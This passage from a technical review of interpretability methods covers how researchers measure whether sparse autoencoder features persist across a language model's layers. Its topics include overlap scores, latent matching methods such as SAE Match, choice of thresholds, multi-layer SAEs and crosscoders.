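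but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that the general "evidence" latent in GPT-2 small fired on 100 tokens and its successor for court evidence on 20 of those. The Jaccard similarity would be 0.2, with a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.2. Two latents that each fire on 60 tokens and share 20 also score 0.2, but there both directions are 0.33. The first pair looks like specialisation, and the second like two loosely related latents.

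Balcells and colleagues used containment to look for latents that combine earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for Estonia has two predecessors with a necessity of at least 0.999, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The Estonia latent almost never fires without both, much like a logical AND. High sufficiency identifies latents that act like a logical OR. A layer-1 latent for the word "Life" fires almost every time either of two layer-0 latents does, one for organisations with "Life" in their name and the other for terms such as "Half-Life". If two such predecessors fired equally often and never together, each would have a Jaccard similarity of at most about 0.5 with the later latent, even if the later latent fired every time either of them did.

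Containment doesn't have Jaccard's ceiling, but it must still be compared with a chance level. For independent latents, sufficiency equals the later latent's firing rate, so a later latent that fires on 90% of tokens has a sufficiency of about 0.9 with every unrelated latent in the previous layer.

None of these scores can replace an intervention. Balcells and colleagues switched off the earlier latent in a sample of pairs and measured how much the later latent's activation changed. The average change grew with Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity, necessity and sufficiency, but the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity.

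### Taking account of rank

Sets also discard order. A latent that barely makes a top-k set counts as much as the strongest one, and the score depends on the choice of $k$. Rank-biased overlap addresses both by comparing two ranked lists at every depth and giving the top more weight. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, define the agreement $A_d$ as the number of items common to the first $d$ places of both lists, divided by $d$. The score is the weighted sum

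$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-r}{r}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, r^{d}$$

The parameter $r$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. Its name, "persistence", is unrelated to features persisting across layers. The factor in front makes identical lists score 1.

The list a, b, c, d has a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 with both a, b, e, f and e, f, a, b. If the lists share nothing further down, rank-biased overlap with $r = 0.9$ is 0.41 for the first comparison and 0.19 for the second. With $r = 0.5$, which puts most of the weight on the first two places, the scores are 0.89 and 0.09. Rank-biased overlap therefore replaces a sharp cut-off with a gradual one, but the researcher still has to choose how gradual it is by setting $r$.

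Researchers who compare search engines use rank-biased overlap because it can handle lists that stop early or share only some items. A TopK SAE also gives a list that stops early, and all the latents it leaves out are tied at zero. Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by an item's identification number inflates the score, because it puts tied items in the same order in both lists. In search-engine data, using this method instead of random tie-breaking changed the score by more than the usual two-decimal precision in 10% of comparisons. One of their remedies averages the agreement over every possible ordering of the tied items.

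Latent numbers from two separately trained dictionaries aren't comparable, so the overlap between lists of them is meaningless, even when measured with rank-biased overlap, which takes rank into account.

### Controls taken from real activations

The hypergeometric test turns the calculation for random sets into a probability. If two sets of $a$ and $b$ latents come at random from a dictionary of $n$, the probability that they share exactly $s$ is

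$$P(s) = \frac{\binom{a}{s}\binom{n-a}{b-s}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

Summing this probability over the observed overlap and all larger overlaps gives a p-value. Unlike the raw score, the test accounts for the set sizes and the dictionary size. Chung and colleagues warn that hypergeometric p-values can be inaccurate for data on where species occur.

For active latents, the larger problem is the assumption that every latent is equally likely to be active. The SAEs in Karne's study had 10 to 20 active latents on average. Random sets of 20 from 16,384 would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.0006, but unrelated English and Russian sentences scored 0.13. Two sets of 20 that share four latents score about 0.11, and under the hypergeometric test the probability of sharing at least four is below 1 in 100 million. Many pairs of unrelated sentences would therefore count as significantly similar under this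 test.

Some latents fire on many inputs. Karne also read every active set at the last token, which is presumably a full stop for most sentences, so even unrelated sentences would have that in common. The score of 0.39 for shared meaning is therefore better judged against the control of 0.13 than against the 0.0006 expected from the uniform calculation. It is three times the control, but more than 600 times the uniform estimate.

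A null matched for firing rate likewise gives the chance level of Jaccard similarity between the sets of tokens on which latents fire. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) studies an SAE that saves storage by allowing each decoder direction only a few non-zero entries. The paper uses such a null to test whether this SAE learns the same latents as an ordinary SAE for the same layer of Pythia-70M. It compares each latent's firing set with those in the ordinary dictionary and calls the latent novel if the highest Jaccard similarity is below 0.1.

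With seven non-zero entries per direction, 85% of the latents were novel, and with 200 entries, 60% were. To test the effect of rarity alone, Mendoza-Smith replaced each latent's firing set with 20 random sets of tokens of the same size. Of these random sets, 97% counted as novel with seven entries and practically all did with 200. Most latents would therefore count as novel whatever they represented. The expected Jaccard similarity of two independent latents reaches 0.1 only if each fires on at least 10% of tokens, and the median novel latent fired on about 1% or less. The real latents matched the ordinary dictionary more often than the random sets did, which is evidence of some agreement between the two SAEs. The paper's main text says the seven-entry SAE's novelty rate is well above this null, but the figures in its appendix put it below.

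Mendoza-Smith's other control compares two ordinary SAEs that differ only in their random seed. It found that 68% of the latents in one were novel relative to the other. The figure for the 200-entry SAE was 60%, so it differed from an ordinary SAE no more than two ordinary SAEs differed from each other. The SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, and longer training might have made SAEs with different seeds more similar.

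The ceiling can't be calculated from a formula, but the seed comparison provides an estimate. Both dictionaries represented the same activations at the same layer, yet only 32% of latents had a counterpart, even at the lenient threshold of 0.1. If SAEs of this quality were compared across two layers, a researcher could therefore expect a match rate of at most about 32%, even if the activations didn't change between those layers.

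## Matching latents between separately trained dictionaries

To count the latents that two dictionaries share, a researcher must first decide which latent in one corresponds to which in the other. Matching them by index does not work, because the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that reordering the latents, along with their encoder and decoder weights, leaves the SAE's output unchanged.

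### The numbering problem

Suppose that a layer copies its whole input, and that the SAEs before and after it learn the same five directions in different orders.

| Feature | Latent before the layer | Latent after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 4 |
| Legal terms | 2 | 5 |
| Digits | 3 | 1 |
| Names | 4 | 2 |
| Questions | 5 | 3 |

A French sentence about a contract activates latents 1 and 2 before the layer and latents 4 and 5 after it. The sets {1, 2} and {4, 5} have a Jaccard similarity of 0. If we renumber the later latents according to the table, {4, 5} becomes {1, 2} and the similarity becomes 1, although the layer itself has not changed.

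With only five latents, some inputs score above 0 by accident. A French sentence full of names activates {1, 4} before the layer and {4, 2} after it, which gives 0.33 because both sets happen to contain the index 4. Such accidents are rare in a dictionary of realistic size, so the score stays near its very low chance level however much the layer copied.

### Rules for pairing latents

The simplest rule pairs each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose decoder direction is most similar by cosine, and accepts the pair if the cosine similarity reaches a threshold. Several latents can have the same nearest neighbour, so the rule is many-to-one, and the match rate can depend on which dictionary the search starts from. If a general latent in an earlier layer splits into two specific ones in a later layer, a search from the later layer may match both to the general latent, while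 a search in the other direction returns only one of them.

Decoder cosine misses any feature whose direction rotates between the layers. Balcells and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 small but dropped it after unpromising early results. They suspected that the organisation of the residual stream might change over several layers. Every latent also has a nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if nothing there is related to it. Among 24,576 random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the nearest neighbour of any given direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

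A stricter rule allows each latent only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which is not always the pairing that looks best for a particular latent. Take two earlier latents, A and B, and two later ones, X and Y, with these cosines:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Under the many-to-one rule, A and B both pair with X. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, because that totals 1.4, while pairing A with X and B with Y totals only 1.0. A is therefore paired at 0.6 instead of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.7, the many-to-one rule matches both earlier latents, but the one-to-one rule matches only B.

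One-to-one pairing stops a single latent from inflating the match rate by matching many others, but it can't represent a feature that splits or merges. If the dictionaries are the same size, it also gives every latent a partner, including latents for features that the layer has just created. It therefore needs a threshold too. Paulo and Belrose found that the two rules matched almost the same share of latents between SAEs trained on the same layer from different random seeds. The difference could be larger between layers, where features can split or merge.

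They also ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which help determine when a latent fires. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The cosine threshold is necessary because a latent's best available partner can still be a poor match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the two runs can agree on many partners while far fewer pairs are strongly aligned.

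The third kind of rule compares activations on a body of text. Balcells and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation for all 604 million pairs of latents in each pair of adjacent layers. Storing the activations would have meant keeping 3 trillion values, so they accumulated running sums instead. Correlation can find a feature after its direction has rotated, but it can also be high between latents that fire for unrelated reasons, and it is unreliable for latents that rarely fire. As a check, Balcells and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and the scores changed by only 0.00019 on average. But most pairs score close to zero with any amount of text, so this average is weak evidence that the scores are stable for the few pairs that might be matches.

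Even well-matched latents may do different jobs. For image models, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested whether ablating one latent in a matched pair predicted the effect of ablating the other. Between 54 and 356 of 512 pairs passed, depending on the setting. None of 4,608 pairs passed after the researchers shuffled the partners, so the matching was clearly better than chance.

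### SAE Match

In 2024, Nikita Balagansky, Ian Maksimov and Daniil Gavrilov applied one-to-one pairing to successive layers of a language model. Their method, which they call SAE Match in *Mechanistic Permutability*, became the starting point for much of the later work. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ of the later layer's latents that brings the two sets of weights as close together as possible. For the decoder directions $d_i$ and $u_j$ of the two layers, the objective is

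$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert d_i - u_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2$$

Each term equals $\lVert d_i \rVert^2 + \lVert u_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 - 2\, d_i \cdot u_{\pi(i)}$. The squared lengths have the same total under every reordering, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products. If all the directions have length 1, this is one-to-one matching by decoder cosine. The full method also includes the encoder weights and the biases. In a test between layers 19 and 20, the decoder alone did about as well as the decoder and encoder together, and the encoder alone did poorly.

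SAE Match differs from plain cosine matching mainly in how it handles scale. The activation vectors grow with depth, but decoder directions of length 1 do not reflect this. The average JumpReLU threshold, however, rises with depth roughly as the vectors do. The method therefore moves the thresholds into the weights, a step called folding. For a latent with encoder direction $e_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and threshold $\theta_i$,

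$$e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2 and an activation of 3, so it adds $3d$ to the reconstruction. After folding, its threshold is 1, its activation is 1.5 and its decoder vector is $2d$. It still adds $3d$, but the length of its decoder vector now reflects its original threshold.

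Folding can change which latents pair up. Let the earlier latents A and B have thresholds of 1 and 4, and the later latents X and Y thresholds of 4 and 1. The cosine is 0.8 for A–X and B–Y, and 0.7 for A–Y and B–X. Without folding, A–X and B–Y are matched because their cosines total 1.6, compared with 1.4 for A–Y and B–X. Folding multiplies each cosine by the thresholds of both latents, so A–X and B–Y now total 6.4, while A–Y and B–X total 11.9. The two high-threshold latents are therefore paired with each other, as are the two low-threshold latents, although their angles are slightly worse. Without folding, a matched latent could point in nearly the right direction but contribute four times too much or too little.

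The growth of the stream as a whole doesn't affect the decoder part of this calculation. If every threshold at the later layer doubled, every total would double and the same pairing would be chosen. Folding changes the decoder matching only because thresholds differ between latents in the same layer. When the objective also includes the encoder, a common scale factor matters because it changes the relative weight of the encoder and decoder.

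The researchers tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 latents at each of the model's 26 layers. Folded matching gave a lower squared error than unfolded matching, but this was almost guaranteed because they measured the error on the folded weights, which is the error that folded matching minimises. Two measures that the method doesn't optimise give better evidence. For the first, a language model compared the descriptions of paired latents and classified their meanings as the same, possibly the same, or different. It made about 1,600 comparisons, along 100 chains of matched latents spanning 16 layers. Folding improved the results of these comparisons, and it also raised the second measure, the probability that paired latents fired together.

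### Depth and sparsity

Match quality depended heavily on depth. Before layer 10, the language model judged almost no pairs to have the same description, but the share rose after that. The probability that paired latents fired together also rose with depth, but it was above zero even in the early layers, so the method had found some related latents there that the descriptions didn't reveal.

*Mechanistic Permutability* offers two explanations. One is that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which a short description captures badly. The other is that sparsity varies between early layers. The average number of active latents in layers 0 to 5 was 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68, and a one-to-one pairing can't be accurate on a given input if one layer has twice as many active latents as the next. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar averages, the matched latents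 rebuilt the next layer's activations better. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the judgements were still poor between layers 5 and 10, where the averages only ranged from 68 to 77.

They also compared five pairs of SAEs with different sparsity at layers 20 and 21. The matched latents explained most of the variance in layer 21 when about 70 were active on average. With fewer, the SAEs left out too much of the activation. With more than 100, there were more latents to match, and the researchers think wrong matches added noise.

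Sparsity also affects which latents an SAE learns. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched latents between SAEs of the same width that differed in how many latents could be active at once. At a width of 512, 76.0% of the latents in an SAE with 32 active had a counterpart in an SAE with 128 active. At a width of 32,768, only 50.3% of the latents in an SAE with 64 active had a counterpart in an SAE with 128 active. If the SAEs of two layers differ this much in sparsity, the match rate between them may be low for that reason alone.

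Matches also weakened as the distance between layers grew. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the descriptions of matched latents remained noticeably similar for about five layers. The researchers compared matching distant layers directly with chaining together the pairings of adjacent layers. Chaining worked adequately over short distances but diverged from the direct solution over longer ones. After one wrong link, the rest of the chain follows the wrong latent, so if 90% of the links at each step were right, only about 59% of five-step chains would be right throughout.

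### Skipping a layer

If matched latents really are the same features, they should be able to stand in for a layer's computation. SAE Match tests this by leaving a layer out. The test encodes the state before the layer with that state's own SAE, renumbers the latents according to the matching, and decodes them with the SAE of the state after the layer:

$$\hat{h}_{\ell+1} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell+1)}\, P\, f_\ell(h_\ell) + b_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell+1)}$$

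Here $f_\ell(h_\ell)$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and $P$ is the matrix that reorders it. The model then continues from $\hat{h}_{\ell+1}$, skipping the attention and MLP blocks in between. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's prediction loss only slightly. The increase was smallest on ordinary web text, and on code the method did worse at the last layer.

Most of this apparent persistence may come from the residual stream. A layer adds to its input, so the state before the layer is often a fair approximation of the state after it, even without matching. The researchers tested this by decoding the earlier layer's latents with that layer's own decoder and using the result as the next state. Matching did worse than this substitute in the early layers and only equalled it in later ones. In the sparsity test at layers 20 and 21, matching raised the loss more than the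 substitute did.

The later dictionary therefore contains reasonable replacements for many earlier directions, but the matching can't add information about what the skipped layer did, because reordering the activations can't switch on a latent for something that layer would have computed. The researchers also tested replacing the decoder directions of only the closest pairs. Explained variance was generally higher when they set a stricter limit on the distance within a pair, which suggests that the one-to-one rule had forced some latents into bad matches.

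### What later work added

Paulo and Belrose raised a more serious problem with the Gemma results. They learned from the team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed, and they think SAE Match's success probably depends on this. Pairing the latents by number gave a high error in the SAE Match experiments, so the shared seed did not preserve the numbering. But it may still have led the SAEs of neighbouring layers to learn similar directions where several would have worked equally well.

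In their own experiment, they trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. Only 42% of the latents met their definition of shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Like Mendoza-Smith's seed comparison, these results suggest an upper limit on match rates between layers whose SAEs have independent seeds, though the limit may differ somewhat for the residual stream.

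SAE Match compares one residual-stream dictionary with the next, so it does not show where an unmatched latent came from. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* follows a 2025 paper by Laptev and colleagues in looking for each later latent's nearest neighbour in the output of the MLP block as well as in the earlier residual stream. A close match in the MLP output suggests that the block wrote the feature, but most of the strong causal effects in the study's main experiment involved no close match in either place.

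### Choosing the threshold

Each of these rules produces a score, and a match rate requires a decision about which scores are high enough. Suppose that the best matches for five latents have cosines of 0.95, 0.75, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.15. If these pairs are one-to-one, the threshold alone can move the result from mostly shared to mostly different:

| Threshold | Matches | Match rate | Jaccard similarity |
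|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0.25 |

Researchers have used all of these thresholds for decoder cosine. Squaring a cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, and squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a linear fit accounts for.

| Threshold | Squared | Used by | Basis |
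|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine 0.3 | 9% | *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | Three times the average for random pairs |
| Cosine 0.4 | 16% | *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* | A reference value, credited to Paulo and Belrose |
| Cosine 0.7 | 49% | Paulo and Belrose | The distribution of scores between two seeds |
| Correlation 0.95 | 90% | Balcells and colleagues | Human judgement of explanation pairs |

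Two latents can count as a match at a cosine of 0.3, where 91% of each one's squared length is at right angles to the other. That threshold is reasonable for deciding whether two directions are related at all, but being related is a weaker claim than representing the same feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* provides some evidence of this difference. It also scores pairs by how many standard deviations their cosine lies above the average for random pairs, and treats 3 as significant. But the weakly matched pairs whose explanations had little in common were those scoring below 5, so a pair scoring between 3 and 5 can count as significant and still be in that group. Comparing a cosine with a multiple of the random average also doesn't account for the search, which keeps the best of 24,576 candidates in GPT-2 small.

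Paulo and Belrose based their threshold of 0.7 on the scores, which formed two groups. Latents that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings had an average cosine of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33. The threshold is close to the higher group's average, so it probably rejects many pairs on which the two matchings agreed. Their examples suggest that the threshold is sensible. In a pair with a cosine of 0.75, both descriptions were about percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one description was about abbreviations in legal citations and the other about punctuation marks. However, they picked the low-scoring examples to have one good description and one poor one, which exaggerates the contrast.

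The origin of the 0.4 threshold is less clear. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* credits both 0.4 and 0.7 to Paulo and Belrose, but their definition of a shared latent uses only 0.7. Others have adopted 0.7 as a convention, including *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses it with many-to-one matching. The 0.7 threshold was designed for two SAEs at the same location. It is harder to meet between layers, where directions can rotate.

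Balcells and colleagues found their threshold by trial, starting at a correlation of 0.5. They looked at random pairs of latents near that value and used the machine-written explanations to decide whether the two latents in each pair meant the same thing. They then raised or lowered the threshold and repeated this until they had narrowed it to about 0.95. Some of their examples show why the threshold ended up so high. A pair with a correlation of 0.82 consisted of a latent for long number sequences and one for phone numbers, and a pair at 0.71 combined the surname "Mul" with the city of Varanasi. But they also found several wrong explanations, which make good matches look bad and so push the threshold up.

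*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks latents over the course of a model's training. It matches them one-to-one by their activations and accepts any pair with a correlation of at least 0.5. A latent that splits evenly into two would pass this test, although it fails the one at 0.95.

Published results can depend heavily on the matching criterion. In one study of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a cosine threshold of 0.3 gives 60–70% persistence across most of the later layers. In another study of the same family of SAEs, more than half of the latents have no successor at a correlation threshold of 0.95. The studies use different measures as well as different thresholds, so neither result can be used to correct the other.

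Reporting the match rate at several thresholds shows this dependence. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does so for GPT-2 SAEs trained from different seeds. As the cosine threshold rose, the share of stable latents fell for every type of SAE, but ordinary ReLU-style SAEs remained the most stable, followed by JumpReLU SAEs and then TopK SAEs. One type of SAE can therefore have a higher match rate than another across a range of thresholds, even when neither rate means much by itself.

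## Dictionaries shared by several layers

If several layers share one dictionary, researchers can compare the layers' active sets directly, without matching latents first. The three main ways to share a dictionary are to train one SAE on every layer, give all the layers a single set of activations, or run one layer's SAE on another layer. Each relies on some property of a feature staying the same while the feature persists, and can give misleading results if that property changes.

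### One SAE for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual stream after every layer. They treated each layer's vector as a separate training example, so a 12-layer model gave 12 examples per token. All layers shared the same encoder and decoder, which assumes that a feature keeps the same direction across layers.

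Most experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens of training text. The dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 32,768 for the smallest model, and up to 32 latents could be active on each vector. Lawson and colleagues rescaled every vector to a standard size so the longer vectors of later layers would not dominate training.

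They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on at later ones. To test this, they turned the activations of latent $j$ on token $t$ into a distribution over layers:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(h_\ell(t))}{\sum_{\ell'} f_j(h_{\ell'}(t))}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads across layers. Over 10 million tokens, the average latent's variance was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all latents together, depending on the model. Most latents were therefore used at many layers. On a single token, however, a latent's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over the whole sample.

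A latent can fire only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. The variance of its firing layer is then 9 over the two tokens but 0 on each token alone. Both layers use the latent, but it is never in both of their active sets for the same token. Two layers can therefore use many of the same latents and still have a low Jaccard similarity on every token.

The single-token figure makes latents look more short-lived than they may be, because variance grows roughly with the square of the number of layers a latent spans. In a 12-layer model, a latent spread evenly over all the layers has a variance of 11.9. If it were active at three consecutive layers whenever it fired, its variance on one token would be 0.67, or 5.6% of the total. In a 24-layer model, a run of seven layers would give about 8%. Plots of an example sentence about John and Mary going to a store are more direct evidence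 of single-layer activity, since they show most latents active at only one layer.

Counting layers gives a different result for the large sample. Lawson and colleagues counted a latent as active at a layer if it fired on more than 0.1% of tokens there, and found that the average latent was active at no more than about a fifth of the layers. They warn that this result depends strongly on the threshold. With 32 of 32,768 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on just under 0.1% of the vectors, so the threshold excludes many latents at every layer.

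*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shares a dictionary across layers by adding a small router that picks one layer for each token and passes only that layer's vector to the SAE. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, this produced 22.5% more interpretable features than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents. The method can show where a feature is strongest, but not how many layers it persists through, because the SAE receives only one layer per token.

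### Features that rotate

A single shared direction can't keep representing a feature that rotates from layer to layer. Suppose a feature keeps its strength but turns by 30° at each layer, always in the same plane. The component along its original direction falls to 87% after one layer, 50% after two and zero after three. A multi-layer SAE would need a second latent to represent the rotated feature, and the first would switch off as though the feature had disappeared.

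Lawson and colleagues tried to allow for this with tuned lenses, affine maps that translate each layer's vectors into the final layer's coordinates. They expected latents to span more layers as a result. The spread did increase on single tokens, but over the large sample the average latent's share of the variance fell to about 37–41%.

This result doesn't rule out rotation. A tuned lens is fitted to reproduce the model's final predictions, so it may not align features that affect those predictions only indirectly. The lenses may also have failed to bring the layers closer together. When Lawson and colleagues used them with ordinary single-layer SAEs in Pythia-70M, the SAEs' errors on other layers were higher than without the lenses in 18 of 20 pairings, although the lenses also changed the space in which the errors were measured.

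They also checked whether the dictionary contained several copies of the same feature for different layers. Few pairs of latents had similar decoder directions, which suggests that exact or nearly exact copies were rare. However, a feature that rotates a long way between layers would need copies with dissimilar directions, and this check would miss them.

### One activation, with a decoder for each layer

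A crosscoder allows rotation but assumes that a feature's activation is the same at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compute one list of activations from all the layers together, then use a separate decoder to rebuild each layer:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h_\ell(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

$$\hat{h}_\ell(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

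Training minimises the total reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell(x) - \hat{h}_\ell(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert$$

Here $d_i^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. These vectors can have any length, which indicates how strongly the latent contributes at each layer. If a latent's decoder norms over five layers are 0, 0.4, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, its contribution starts at the second layer, peaks at the third and is almost gone by the fifth. The cosine between its decoder vectors at two layers measures how much its direction changes between them.

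Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents in their 18-layer model peaked at one layer and weakened before and after it. The decline was sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many latents had substantial norms at most or all layers. Some kept a stable direction while they were strong, and others lasted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

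For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder also reached a much lower training loss on new data than 18 separate SAEs, because it could represent a feature once instead of relearning it at each layer. This implies that the layers share a lot of linearly correlated structure. But crosscoders needed about twice as much computation as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

A second experiment examined what an MLP block does. In this crosscoder, the encoder read only the residual stream before the block, while the decoders reconstructed both that stream and the block's output. Some latents were present only before the block, some only in its output, and some in both. One latent found only in the output fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for particular words of this kind.

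Latents found in both places often had a different direction in each, and the two directions had only a weak positive correlation on average. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks relay many features without changing them nonlinearly but write them along a different axis, which would explain the difference. For example, if the residual stream carries a feature at strength 1 and the block adds the same feature at strength 0.5 along a perpendicular direction, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.89 with the original. The original component is still present, so the layer has both copied the feature and rotated it.

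A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation for all layers, so it can't show whether a latent is active at one layer and inactive at another on the same input. Lawson and colleagues started with a similar design and abandoned it partly for this reason. The basic crosscoder also reads every layer at once, so its reconstruction of an early layer can use information that the model computed later. Lindsey and colleagues tested a version in which each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, but it needed three to four times as many latents to perform as well.

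The two designs can therefore give different results for the same feature. If a feature rotates quickly across layers but fires on the same tokens throughout, it will look long-lived in a crosscoder and short-lived in a multi-layer SAE. If a feature keeps its direction but is active at different layers on different tokens, only the multi-layer SAE can represent it with a single latent.

### How the sparsity penalty can hide a feature

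A crosscoder can also compare two models, with a decoder for each model instead of each layer. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of a million latents, between 4,000 and 5,000 appeared exclusive to each model, and most of these had no obvious interpretation. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that the sparsity penalty in such crosscoders can make a latent look exclusive to one model when both share it.

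The training loss above explains how this can happen. Suppose that a feature contributes $c_\ell$ to layer $\ell$ whenever it is active, and that one latent has to represent it. Let $w_\ell$ be the latent's activation multiplied by its decoder norm at that layer. The loss at each layer is then

$$(c_\ell - w_\ell)^2 + \lambda w_\ell$$

which is smallest at $w_\ell = c_\ell - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c_\ell$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, contributions of 2 and 0.4 at two layers become 1.5 and 0. The latent looks exclusive to the first layer, even though the feature is present at both.

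The same argument applies whether the decoders belong to models or layers, and the problem may be worse for layers. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer separately, so as the residual stream grows, a copied component becomes weaker in the later layers' data. The nearly fivefold growth in GPT2-XL would shrink a contribution of 2 to about 0.4. Growth of the stream might therefore explain part of the gradual decline that Lindsey and colleagues observed, and the penalty could reduce a weak contribution to zero.

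The penalty can also split a shared feature into two latents, each exclusive to one layer. One latent with activation $f$ and decoder norms of 1 at two layers incurs a penalty of $\lambda f(1 + 1)$. Two latents that fire on the same tokens with the same activation, each with a norm of 1 at its own layer and 0 at the other, incur the same total penalty. They also reconstruct the activations equally well, so only the limited size of the dictionary favours the shared latent.

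Lindsey and colleagues mention an alternative penalty that treats a latent's decoders as one long vector and uses its length, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert^2}$. In the first example, this would give about 1.51 and 0.30 instead of 1.5 and 0, so the feature would remain visible at both layers. In the second, the penalty would be $1.41\lambda f$ for the shared latent and $2\lambda f$ for the separate pair. They recommend this alternative when finding latents specific to a layer or model is not important, but they used the other penalty in all their experiments.

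A decoder norm of zero is weak evidence that a feature has disappeared, especially when the layers are far apart. One check is to keep the latent's activations fixed and refit its decoder without the penalty at the layer where the norm is zero. In the first example, this would recover the missing contribution of 0.4. A substantial norm at both layers is better evidence of persistence, but it shows only that the same latent activation helps reconstruct both layers. The later contribution could be something new that the model computed from the feature.

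### One layer's SAE at another layer

Running one layer's SAE unchanged on another layer also keeps the numbering the same and requires no further training. Lawson and colleagues tested this with SAEs for the first five of Pythia-70M's six layers. The table shows the share of variance each SAE left unexplained.

| SAE trained on | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
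| Layer 0 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Layer 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Layer 2 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Layer 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Layer 4 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| All layers | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Moving an SAE by one layer at least tripled its error, except from layer 4 to layer 3, where the error nearly tripled. The vectors had a standard size, so growth of the residual stream can't explain this, though it might explain the result for the layer-8 SAE of GPT-2 small. For every pair of neighbouring layers, the later layer's SAE did better on the earlier layer than the earlier layer's SAE did on the later one. We would expect this if each layer mostly keeps its input and adds something new, because the later SAE has to represent both, while the earlier SAE has no latents for the additions.

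The SAE trained on all the layers did almost as well at each layer as an SAE with the same number of latents trained on that layer alone. This could happen even if the layers don't share most of their features, because a large dictionary can reserve different latents for different layers. The poor transfer between single-layer SAEs suggests that the shared SAE may partly do this.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* scores how well each SAE latent transfers between layers of a 12-layer image model. It runs an SAE trained at one layer on another layer's activations, then computes the rank correlation between each latent's activations at the two layers over a set of images. A low score may mean that the feature has disappeared, rotated, shifted or split.

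For comparison, the study trains an independent SAE at the other layer and takes the highest correlation between the original latent and any latent in that SAE. This score can detect a feature that has rotated, if the second SAE has learned it. The study keeps the higher of the two scores for each latent, so a feature looks absent only if both methods miss it.

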